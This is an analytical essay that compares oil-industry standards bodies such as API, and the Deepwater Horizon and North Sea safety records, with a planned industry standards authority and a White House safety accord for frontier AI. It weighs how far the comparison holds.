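# Where the comparison between oil-industry standards and frontier AI standards breaks down

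## Oil-industry standards and the planned standards bodies for frontier AI

A technical standard is a written specification for how to make, test or operate something. Some standards are meant to make parts from different makers fit together, and others to prevent equipment failures or keep the running of dangerous sites orderly. Governments write some standards, but in many industries companies write most of them through an association, and regulators later turn parts of them into law. Oil and gas companies have worked this way for about a century. In 2026, three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems began planning their own standards body, and six technology companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. The oil industry is an obvious candidate for a precedent because it has a long record of what happens when the companies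 that create a hazard also write the rules for controlling it.

### The oil industry's standards bodies

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is a US trade association, founded in 1919 to promote the interests of the petroleum industry, and is the industry's main lobbyist in the United States. It has around 600 members, according to Nieves-Zárate's *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, from the international majors to small independent firms, and including pipeline operators, refiners, shippers and equipment suppliers. API set up a standards department in 1923 and published its first standard, on drill pipe threads, a year later. Crews screw lengths of drill pipe together as the hole gets deeper, so they can use pipe from two different mills on the same rig only if the threads match. The first problem API solved was therefore compatibility,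 and its documents about safety management came much later. API now has more than 800 standards, according to its own page, *Standards*.

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP), based in London, is more international than API but covers less of the industry. Its members are mainly companies that explore for and produce oil and gas, and it publishes guidance, shared purchasing specifications and safety statistics for them. It does not cover refining or retail, which take up a good part of API's catalogue.

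API drafts its standards in committees whose members come from oil companies, equipment makers, drilling contractors and sometimes government. The US offshore regulator, for example, helped write one of API's safety documents in the early 1990s. The procedure follows rules from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits standards writers across US industry. Anyone with a direct interest may take part, and no single interest may dominate. Members vote on a draft, the committee has to answer written objections, and participants who think the procedure was unfair can appeal. Approval takes consensus, which ANSI defines as substantial agreement, more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. The committee must then revise, reaffirm or withdraw the standard, normally at least every five years, although API can issue corrections and addenda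 in between.

Certification is a separate step, because buyers want to know whether a particular valve meets the standard. Under its Monogram Program, API licenses manufacturers to stamp the API mark on their products. Auditors first check the plant's quality system and whether the plant can make the product to the specification, and they audit it again during the licence term.

### How a private standard becomes law

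An API standard binds only companies that write it into a contract, unless a regulator incorporates it by reference. The regulator does this by citing the standard's title and edition in a regulation, which gives the cited text the force of law. In US federal rules, the citation covers only the named edition. When API publishes a new edition, the old one stays binding until the agency amends its rule, so the law can lag behind the industry's current standard.

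US agencies have a legal as well as a practical reason to work like this. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them, where practical, to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own. The government's guidance on the act describes such bodies in terms close to ANSI's: open participation, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus.

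In 1993, API published Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), a voluntary guide to running an offshore safety and environmental management programme. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers in 2010, the federal offshore regulator made such programmes compulsory, which API had long opposed. Every operator on the US Outer Continental Shelf, the seabed under federal control, must now have a programme that meets or exceeds the third edition of RP 75, published in 2004. A 2013 amendment to the regulation added four elements beyond the thirteen in RP 75, including an authority to stop unsafe work and a plan for employee participation.

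The same amendment made three other industry documents binding, all on auditing and all from the Center for Offshore Safety, a unit that API created in 2011. It also required compliance with an international standard for organisations that accredit auditors. The safety management part of the US offshore rules alone thus depends on at least five privately written documents.

Enforcement also relies on private organisations. The regulator, now called the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), approves an accreditation body, which accredits firms to audit the operators. Each operator then sends BSEE the audit report with a plan for correcting the problems found. BSEE approved the Center for Offshore Safety as the accreditation body in 2015, and it was still the only one when Nieves-Zárate wrote. BSEE introduced this system after a first round of audits in which operators could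 use their own staff, and the methods, scope and report formats differed so much that BSEE could not tell how well many of the programmes worked. BSEE found the second round's reports more consistent but too general, because the auditors had assessed each management system as a whole rather than concentrating on particular operations such as drilling or well maintenance. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates industrial accidents, warned that without BSEE's own checks on audit quality the scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation".

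Regulators outside the United States also rely on API standards. In 2010, IOGP examined how fourteen national regulators used standards in their regulatory documents and found that API's were referenced most, 225 times. The count is good evidence that regulators used API standards widely, but it is sixteen years old, comes from an industry association, and does not show whether the standards prevented any accidents.

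### Four kinds of rule

Standards and regulations differ in what they require, and much of the argument about AI standards depends on this difference. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in the US National Academies' study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, sorts rules into four kinds by combining two distinctions. A rule can require a means, such as installing a device, or an end, such as keeping pollution under a limit. It can also target either one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm or the harm as a whole.

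| Kind of rule | What it commands | Oil example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive standard | A named piece of equipment, action or test | Build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Leaves little room for a better method |
| Performance standard | A measurable result for one part of the problem | Keep the oil in a platform's discharges below a set concentration | The result can be costly or difficult to measure reliably |
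| Management-based requirement | An analysis of the company's own risks and a system to control them | Run an offshore safety and environmental management programme | The regulator may lack the expertise to judge each company's plan |
| General duty | Avoidance of the harm itself, backed by penalties or liability | Bear the cost of a spill under the Oil Pollution Act | Companies may discount a rare disaster, or go bankrupt before they pay for it |

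Regulators usually combine the four kinds, and a single offshore platform can fall under all of them at once. API's catalogue includes both prescriptive standards, such as a pipe-thread specification, and management-based ones, such as RP 75.

The usual labels for these rules are confusing. People mostly use "prescriptive" for the first kind, often as a criticism, and "performance-based" for the second, often as praise. But some professionals also call management-based rules "performance-based", because such rules leave the choice of equipment to the company. The National Academies object that these rules set no level of performance. They prescribe actions (analyse the risks, write a plan, train the staff, audit the results), and a company cannot substitute another way of managing itself. For example, Nieves-Zárate reports that specialists regard the rule built on RP 75 as the federal offshore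 regulator's first performance-based safety and environmental rule, yet it mainly requires companies to run a management programme and sets no limit on spills or injuries. A call for "performance-based" AI standards could therefore refer to either a measured result or a management system.

Each kind of rule requires different knowledge. The writer of a prescriptive standard has to know which action prevents which failure. A performance standard needs a result that somebody can measure. A management-based requirement requires less knowledge from the rule-writer and more from the company and its auditors, so the National Academies count it as an option where outcomes are difficult to measure directly. General duties require the least advance knowledge, but where the harm could be catastrophic, penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control.

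### Frontier AI and model weights

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. Companies train these systems by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program changes the weights little by little to improve the network's outputs. Engineers do not set the weights by hand, and nobody can yet tell from them everything that the model will do in a new situation. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, copy it, or change its behaviour with further training. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access to the models. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can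 download. Because the word "frontier" moves with the state of the art, a standards body for frontier AI has to decide repeatedly which models it covers, a problem that does not arise with an oil-industry product such as drill pipe.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The planned industry body began as a proposal for something closer to a regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called for a US-led organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release and could slow the industry down if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. He expected industry to provide most of the money, since the body would have to hire first-rate technical staff and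 pay for computing power to run large tests. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described the companies and the administration as close to agreeing on such a body.

That agreement did not come. The White House drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the joint regulator. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. This part comes from 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language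 summary of reporting by the US technology publication The Information.

OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies meant to go ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

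In 李's account, the authority would have four main jobs. It would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, decide how laboratories carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors. Three of the companies already work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group that they founded with Microsoft. The new body is supposed to be more directly involved in testing than the Forum is.

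The working group had not settled the terms of membership. It also had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office in the US Department of Commerce that already does some of this work. Some members thought the center's resources were too small. The authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, and the group expected Meta and many open-weight developers to fall outside the first round, though a more capable model could bring them in later. The group had discussed candidates for the top posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as leader and Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, as scientific adviser, but it had not yet approached all of them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added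 that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

These details come largely from one publication's unnamed sources, and plans at this stage can change. As of early December 2026, the September reports were still the fullest public account, and there was no news of a launch.

Critics objected to the idea before it was named. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and wrote that the real dispute is over who writes the rules and who may take part. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution because they need to be seen responding to public worry, whether or not the institution can solve the problem.

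### The White House Accord

The second initiative has more signatories but less formal structure. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed what the administration calls an accord on "Super Intelligence", its preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

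The September text had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) gives the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company is to have | By when |
|---|---|
| A group of its own staff who watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
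| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| A minimum set of in-house standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a target only) | End of January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, so they are not regulations, which the National Academies define as binding commands. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Of the four kinds of rule, nearly everything in the table resembles a management-based requirement, since it calls for a team, an auditor, a plan or a committee. None of the five items requires a particular safeguard or sets a measurable level of safety. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so six companies could each meet the deadline with a different document.

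The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, but the body that is supposed to qualify those auditors may not exist until 2027. The first round of safety-management audits under US offshore regulation took place in much the same situation, before anyone had agreed on who was fit to audit or what a report should contain, and BSEE could do little with many of the results. The AI companies could avoid this by agreeing among themselves on a common scope and format before the audits, but the published deadlines do not require it.

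### FINRA as the model, and API as the likeness

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is reportedly modelled on FINRA. Neither the companies nor the press reports name API as a model, and FINRA is a very different kind of organisation from API. FINRA writes conduct rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Its powers come from federal law. With few exceptions, firms that deal in securities with the public must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and reviews its disciplinary decisions.

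The September plan has no statute behind it, so a company could decline to join the authority, or leave once a rule became expensive. Expulsion would hurt a member's reputation and perhaps lose it some customers, but the company could still do business. Hassabis's original proposal included a role for the US government and was closer to FINRA than the three companies' current plan is. API writes standards for its own industry, has no legal power over anyone, and depends on customers, insurers or governments to give those standards force. The main reason to study the oil record is that the authority may end up working the same way, even though its stated model comes from finance.

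One obvious way to make the authority's standards binding would then be to incorporate them into law by reference. In the same month as the report on the authority, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, so regulators may soon be looking for technical standards to cite, as the fourteen regulators in IOGP's survey cited API's. In the United States, a body of three companies with no seats for competitors, customers or independent researchers would have difficulty showing the openness and balance of interests expected of a voluntary consensus body. An agency could still cite its standards, but would not be instructed to prefer them.

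The hazards of developing frontier AI are also more like those of operating an offshore well than those of stockbroking, although wells and models fail in very different ways. FINRA mostly deals with how brokers treat their customers, whereas API's safety standards deal with engineered systems that can fail suddenly and injure people who aren't the company's customers.

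## What the comparison claims, premise by premise

The oil record supports a standards body for frontier AI only by way of an argument with several steps, and someone who rejects one step may accept the rest. In full, the argument is:

1. Standards that the industry wrote for itself made oil and gas operations safer.
2. They did so because the engineering was settled, companies recorded their failures, outsiders could inspect the installations, the companies could coordinate, and people could measure the hazards.
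3. Frontier AI is like oil and gas in these five respects.
4. A similar standards body would therefore make frontier AI safer.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) makes much the same argument from aviation and nuclear power. It holds that company consortia were key to improving safety in both industries, and it turns four lessons from each into recommendations for AI industry groups and national regulators. The oil industry's record is more disputed, so premise 1 needs more defence here than it would in that paper.

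Critics of such comparisons often attack premise 3 by saying that the two fields are too different. But premise 2 may also be wrong, because it is a claim about what made standards work in oil, and the oil industry did not fully meet all five conditions. API opposed changes to the US incident-reporting rule that would have helped identify safety risks. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), from a study of offshore risk in the Gulf of Mexico, found the industry's safety data still too immature to estimate its overall risk of catastrophic failure. If oil standards reduced harm anyway, they did so without good measurement of the largest risks, and an AI industry that cannot measure its largest risks would be less unusual than it first seems.

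### Which differences matter

A difference between oil and AI is relevant to the comparison if it prevents one of the steps by which a standard reduces harm. First, somebody has to identify a way in which an operation can go wrong. The drafters then have to find a requirement that makes this less likely, and the companies that control the hazard have to follow it. Someone must be able to tell whether they have. After an accident, the drafters must be able to learn enough to correct the standard.

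Unlike an oil operator, which controls the well that a drilling standard covers, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. A standard for operating the model safely would then bind a company that no longer operates it.

The physical form of the product matters much less than people might expect. An oil platform is made of steel and an AI model is a file of numbers, but that difference is irrelevant to, for example, a rule that companies must report serious incidents within three days. An oil company reporting a gas leak and an AI developer reporting a theft of model weights both need a definition of "serious", staff who notice the event, and somebody to receive the report.

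Whether a difference matters can also depend on the kind of standard. Publishing a model's weights defeats a standard for how the developer runs the model after release, but doesn't affect a requirement to test it before release. Anyone who objects that AI is different therefore has to name the standard that the difference would defeat. Even then, many differences weaken a step without breaking it, so people have to judge how much weakening the standard can withstand.

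### Did industry standards make oil and gas safer?

One widely repeated comparison seems to count against premise 1. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies worked in both places, so the commission thought the cause was differing cultures and regulatory systems, not the business itself. Its figures came from three data sets, and *The spill report—2* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2011) set out the gap in each.

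| Who compiled the data | Period | Death rate compared with Europe's |
|---|---|---|
| International Association of Drilling Contractors | 2004–2009 | US rate about five times as high |
| IOGP | 2004–2009 | North American rate nearly four times as high |
| International Regulators' Forum, a group of offshore safety regulators | 2007–2009 | US rate about eight times as high |

The commission put part of the blame on the way the United States relied on API. Weaver (2014), in *Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster*, notes that federal rules incorporated about 80 of the industry's 240 recommended standards, although it was unclear whether the regulator had the expertise to judge them. One industry representative told the National Commission that API's proposed safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already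 reach. The commission held that API's lobbying compromised its work on standards, because API regularly resisted rules that would raise the industry's costs. The federal rules also had serious gaps in two areas that mattered in the Deepwater Horizon blowout. They contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well, and none for the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure in the well to see whether oil or gas leaks in.

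### How the North Sea got its safety cases

Norway and the United Kingdom had already changed their systems after disasters of their own. In March 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a floating accommodation unit in the Norwegian sector, capsized and 123 people died. Norway's regulator afterwards replaced approval of operations with consent, which it gave once the operator had demonstrated that its safety and risk management systems were good enough.

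British offshore rules were detailed and prescriptive until the late 1980s. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that the rules encouraged companies to comply with the text and gave them little reason to study the particular hazards of each platform. In July 1988, on the Piper Alpha platform, flammable vapour escaped from a pump that the crew had restarted after maintenance, and the explosions killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, and 1992 regulations required a safety case for each installation.

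In a safety case, the operator identifies the major hazards, describes how it controls them, and argues that it has made the risks to people "as low as is reasonably practicable". It may not run the installation until it has shown that it can control these hazards, and it has to keep the safety case up to date. North Sea operators had to make this case for the whole installation, whereas American operators before 2010 could largely satisfy their regulator by having the prescribed equipment and passing an inspection.

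### Why the gap cannot isolate the effect of standards

North Sea companies use industry standards too. Acheampong and colleagues treat adopting best-practice standards as an essential part of the safety-case system, and Norway keeps a minimum set of prescriptive requirements alongside its broader goals. The American system also went beyond prescriptive rules. For deepwater projects, federal regulators had long reviewed operating plans through a process that the National Academies describe as quite similar to a safety case, and notably successful. The fatality comparison is therefore between two mixtures of industry standards and government regulation, and it cannot establish what would have happened in either place without the standards.

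The regulators also differed in quality. Weaver reports that only 50 of the 2,298 violations US inspectors cited in 2009 had a documented follow-up inspection. *Lessons from the North Sea*, a paper that argues against importing the British system, counts 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. A good standard that nobody enforces could produce the same death rate as a weak one that everyone follows.

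Working conditions also differ. Oil & Gas Journal points out that Gulf installations are smaller and more numerous than those in the North Sea, workers transfer between them many times more often, and boat traffic is heavier. Each transfer carries a risk that has little to do with who wrote the drilling standards.

Bud's Offshore Energy's *international offshore safety performance data* (2010) lists common problems with the data: some data sets leave out contractors, depend on voluntary submissions, lack verification or use inconsistent definitions. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) adds that companies apparently reported their US working hours inconsistently or incompletely before 2010. If the regulator counted the deaths but missed some of the hours, the US fatality rate came out too high. This would matter most for the eightfold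 gap, because the regulators' forum gets its figures from national regulators.

A death rate over six years is also weak evidence about the risk of disasters. The period ends before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and according to the National Academies, experts do not regard trends in everyday injuries as a sign of the risk of major blowouts, explosions and fires. About twenty years passed between a cluster of offshore disasters in the late 1970s and 1980s and the next one. A standard for preventing blowouts could have been failing for most of that time without affecting the death rate. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) treats this as a general difficulty with rules against rare catastrophes, because the events are too infrequent to show readily whether a rule works.

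The industry can look safe or dangerous depending on whether one counts injuries or deaths. API reports injury and illness rates for the oil and gas industry well below those in comparable industries. Yet *Fatal Injuries in Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (Gunter, Hill and colleagues, 2013) found that US oil and gas extraction workers, onshore and offshore together, died at seven times the rate of all US workers from 2003 to 2010. The two figures cover different groups of workers, but either one alone would give a misleading idea of how safe the industry is.

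### Later evidence

Accidental releases of oil and gas are closer to the danger that safety cases are meant to control, since such a release started the Piper Alpha disaster. Acheampong and colleagues analysed releases on UK installations from 1995 to 2011 and found that they fell by 3 to 4 per cent a year, after allowing for location, water depth, and the type and age of the installation. Major releases fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. They credit the companies and the regulator, in line with the principles behind the safety case. But their data begin three years after the 1992 regulations and cover only one country, so the study cannot establish how releases would have changed under the old rules. When they added the oil price to their model, the yearly fall was no longer statistically significant.

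In a more recent international comparison, *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, Vinnem (2023) concludes that Norway, possibly together with the United Kingdom, still leads the world in offshore safety. The two countries had the lowest rates of major and significant gas leaks among the members of the regulators' forum that reported them for 2011 to 2020. Norway also had the lowest death rate among the countries that recorded any deaths, but the highest rate of severe injuries, perhaps because countries define or report such injuries differently. Vinnem lists twelve known major accidents worldwide in about a decade but found a published investigation report for only one.

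US figures since 2010 do not settle the question. Federal data in the National Academies study show one offshore death a year from 2014 to 2018, then six in 2019, six in 2020 (two of them unrelated to work) and two in 2021. Losses of well control, which can become blowouts, fell to none in 2017 and rose to four in 2021. With numbers this small, a single accident can change a trend. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, US offshore workers worked about 50 million hours in 2020, so each death adds about two to the rate per 100 million hours. The regulators' forum is probably the best international source, but its table for 2022 showed one US death, while Bud's Offshore Energy counted four that year in one helicopter crash on a platform.

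The clearest support for premise 1 is the expert judgement of the National Academies, which concluded in 2023 that technical and equipment standards have long been a foundation for offshore safety. Their reason was that the hardware rarely fails when crews maintain it and use it within its design limits. They also listed updates to more than 250 API standards and recommended practices, a new regulator and compulsory safety management among the changes that had reduced risk since 2010. But they found that the industry had been slower to apply the principles of process safety (preventing large releases, fires and explosions) to daily operations than to equipment design. They criticised RP 75, API's guide to safety management, for its weak treatment of safeguards that depend on human action.

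Premise 1 is therefore more plausible if it is narrowed to say that industry standards made oil equipment more reliable, and contributed to safety where competent regulators checked how companies operated. This version gives less support to the AI companies' plan for a standards authority without government oversight. The closest equivalent to that plan in the oil record is from 1993 to 2010, when RP 75 was voluntary in US waters. The fatality comparison cannot prove that voluntary safety management failed in those years, but nothing in the later evidence shows that it worked.

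### What an imperfect comparison can still do

A comparison between two fields can be useful even if policies from one do not transfer to the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of this analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about AI's risks. Hatz accepts that the differences are large, but finds three uses of the comparison in these works that do not require a close match.

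Some authors borrow concepts. One group adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings in cases such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Still others want to widen the range of policies people will discuss. Governments once seriously considered giving an international body control of atomic energy, so an equally ambitious proposal for AI is at least worth debating.

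The review shows how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but does not test whether the lessons they draw are right. Hatz included only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, and such authors are likely to think the comparison useful. Hatz also reports their warnings about arguing from a single history that nobody can rerun with one thing changed, and these warnings also apply to offshore oil.

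The oil comparison can supply concepts. Oil regulators have decades of experience with near misses, process safety and incorporation by reference, and AI developers have begun to borrow the safety case. A concept can be useful in AI even if the oil industry applied it badly.

The comparison is probably more useful for its warnings. API wrote safety standards while lobbying against safety rules, and the government adopted those standards without enough experts to judge them. Both problems come from who writes the rules, who pays and who checks, and could arise in any industry, whatever it makes. But even a warning applies only if the industries are alike in some relevant way. API's standards had to suit members of very different abilities, which can reduce standards to the lowest common denominator. Three leading AI laboratories might not have this problem, although they would still share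 an interest in rules that none of them finds expensive.

The oil comparison does less to widen the debate than nuclear history does, because a trade association that writes standards is an ordinary institution. The exception is the Norwegian system, since a government that withheld consent until an AI developer had demonstrated adequate control of its risks would go well beyond both the September plan and the White House Accord.

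Using API as a template, by contrast, depends on premises 2 and 3. Oil is a better comparison than nuclear weapons in one respect, because private companies run most of the work, as they do in frontier AI. But a body that copied API's way of writing standards would also need engineering knowledge, failure records, inspections, cooperation between companies and measurements good enough for the standards it wanted to write.

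## Mature engineering and the speed at which AI systems change

Many API standards stay useful for years because much of oil engineering is mature, in three ways that matter to a standards body. Equipment designs change little between revisions of a standard, so the standard still describes the equipment companies use. Engineers can predict from physics how the equipment will behave in untested conditions, so they can draw conclusions from a passed test beyond the conditions of that test. Practitioners also agree on what good practice is. Without that agreement, the committee would have to settle the question before writing the standard, and the text might come out late or vague.

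### The standard for blowout preventers

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of a well. The drill pipe runs through it, and the crew can close the valves if oil or gas starts to force its way up. Some valves are rubber rings that squeeze shut around the pipe. Others are pairs of steel blocks called rams. One type, the blind shear ram, cuts through the pipe and seals the well. API's *Well Control Equipment Systems for Drilling Wells* (2018), usually called Standard 53, sets requirements for installing and testing this equipment.

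The standard has changed slowly. *New Regulations and Impacts on Well Control* (Cummings, 2018), a presentation by the Chevron engineer who then chaired the committee, dates API's first four editions to 1976, 1984, 1997 and 2012. The fifth followed in December 2018, so editions have come almost eleven years apart on average. Reviews usually happen every five years, but a review can reaffirm the existing edition instead of producing a new one, as it did in May 2023. A committee can also ask for more time, but under ANSI's *Explanation of Extension Types*, no standard stays a current American National Standard for more than ten years without a new approval.

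Standard 53 also relies on prediction. The pressure a ram needs to cut a pipe depends on the pipe's size and steel, and on the well pressure acting against the ram. Engineers can cut a sample of pipe at the surface and calculate the pressure the ram will need on the seabed. API's usual mix of companies and regulators revised the standard together, and Cummings describes the aim as having everyone operate the same way.

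Some of this maturity is recent, however. The specific requirement on cutting pressure, and the calculations it calls for, first appeared in the 2012 edition. Until then the document was a recommended practice. After the Deepwater Horizon accident, the committee turned it into a standard with more mandatory ("shall") requirements.

### The Macondo well, 20 April 2010

The Macondo well lay 49 miles off Louisiana under about 5,000 feet of water, and the oil was another 13,000 feet below the seabed. It was BP's first well on that lease, and BP knew little about the local geology. BP designed the well, Transocean supplied the Deepwater Horizon rig and its crew, and Halliburton did the cementing.

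Drillers hold back oil and gas with a column of heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, recounts that the mud at Macondo cracked the rock on 9 April. The crew plugged the cracks, but BP's engineers calculated that drilling to the planned depth of 20,200 feet could open new ones, so they stopped at 18,360 feet.

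The crew then lined the bottom of the well with steel casing, and Halliburton pumped cement into the gap between the casing and the rock. Crews can't see cement set miles below a rig, so they have to judge the result from pressures and volumes. BP worried most that the cement would crack the weak rock again, and it made several compromises to reduce the pressure. It circulated about 350 barrels of mud through the well beforehand, instead of the 2,760 needed for a full circulation. It also had the cement pumped slowly, limited the volume to about 60 barrels, and agreed with Halliburton on a lighter cement foamed with nitrogen.

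BP also used only six centralisers, devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. Halliburton's simulations suggested that six were too few, and BP had flown 15 more to the rig. Its team believed these were the wrong type and left them off, mainly for fear that they would catch on other equipment.

Two tests in Halliburton's own laboratory in February and one in April indicated that the foamed cement was unstable, which can leave the hardened cement porous. Staff then ran a fourth test with twice the preparation time. The result was arguably better, but they may not have had it before pumping began. Halliburton appears to have sent BP only one of the three bad results before the accident, without comment, and the commission found no evidence that BP examined it.

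The cementing ended early on 20 April. The well had returned as much fluid as the crew pumped in, so BP knew the cement had not drained into the rock. BP could tell little from this about where the cement had gone or whether it had sealed the well. But it sent home a team of technicians waiting to examine the cement with acoustic instruments.

The negative-pressure test was the last remaining check on the cement at the bottom of the well. Before the Deepwater Horizon left, its crew had to replace some of the heavy mud in the well with seawater, which would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi). In the test, the crew simulates this drop, releases the remaining pressure and watches the gauge. If the pressure builds up again, something is leaking into the well. The crew bled the pressure from the drill pipe three times that evening, and each time it came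 back, finally reaching 1,400 psi.

According to BP's managers on the rig, a Transocean supervisor attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above a closed valve pressed on the fluid below. The crew then repeated the test on a narrower pipe called the kill line. The pressure there stayed at zero for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The two readings should have been the same. An untried mixture of leftover fluids that BP had used in the well may have clogged the kill line. At 8 p.m. BP's managers, in consultation with the crew, accepted the kill-line reading and declared the test a success.

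The crew began pumping out the mud. Soon after 9 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe started to rise when it should have been falling, but nobody appears to have noticed. At about 9:30 the crew saw an odd pressure difference and stopped the pumps to investigate, but they did not close the well. About ten minutes later mud was spewing onto the rig floor, and at around 9:49 the gas exploded.

The blowout preventer did not seal the well. The crew had closed a rubber ring and a pipe ram, but gas was already above the preventer and the flow may have been too strong for either. After the explosion, crew members pressed the emergency button that should have cut the pipe and released the rig, but it did not work. An automatic backup should then have closed the blind shear ram. Investigators later found low batteries in one of the backup's two control units and faulty valves in the other. The National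 Commission finished its report before the government's forensic examination was complete, so it left the cause open. Det Norske Veritas, the Norwegian firm that carried out the examination, concluded in March 2011 that the drill pipe had buckled and part of it was trapped between the ram's blocks, which kept them from closing fully.

Eleven men died, and the rig burned and sank. More than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico, and the accident cost BP tens of billions of dollars.

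### Safety practice had not kept up with deep water

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that investment in safety, containment and spill response had "failed to keep pace" with the rapid move into deep water. Clean-up crews relied on booms, chemical dispersants and skimmers, as they had after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill 21 years earlier. The newest edition of API's document on blowout preventers was then 13 years old.

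The negative-pressure test was the last check on the cement, but neither federal rules nor the industry's written protocols required it or explained how to run it and interpret the results. BP and Transocean had no internal procedure for the test and had not formally trained their staff to do it. The industry had no agreed way of doing the test that a standard could have recorded.

BP's plan for leaving the well also kept changing. BP wrote four versions between 12 and 20 April, and the first did not include a negative-pressure test. Its managers on the rig saw the final version only on the day of the accident. The National Commission found no evidence that anyone had formally assessed the risks of these changes.

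The commission, however, traced most of the mistakes to poor management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean rather than to the difficulty of the engineering, and concluded that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout. BP could have put heavier mud in the well or set a second plug before removing the mud, both well-known methods. Bad cement was also a known danger, as the federal regulator had found in a 2007 study that cementing problems were among the most significant factors in blowouts from 1992 to 2006. On the night of the accident, only a leak into the well could explain the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe.

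Macondo is therefore much better evidence that the industry's shared practice had fallen behind what its companies were attempting than that oil engineers lacked the science to drill in deep water. Oil standards failed where the engineering was changing fast, even though the people on the rig could rely on well-understood physics.

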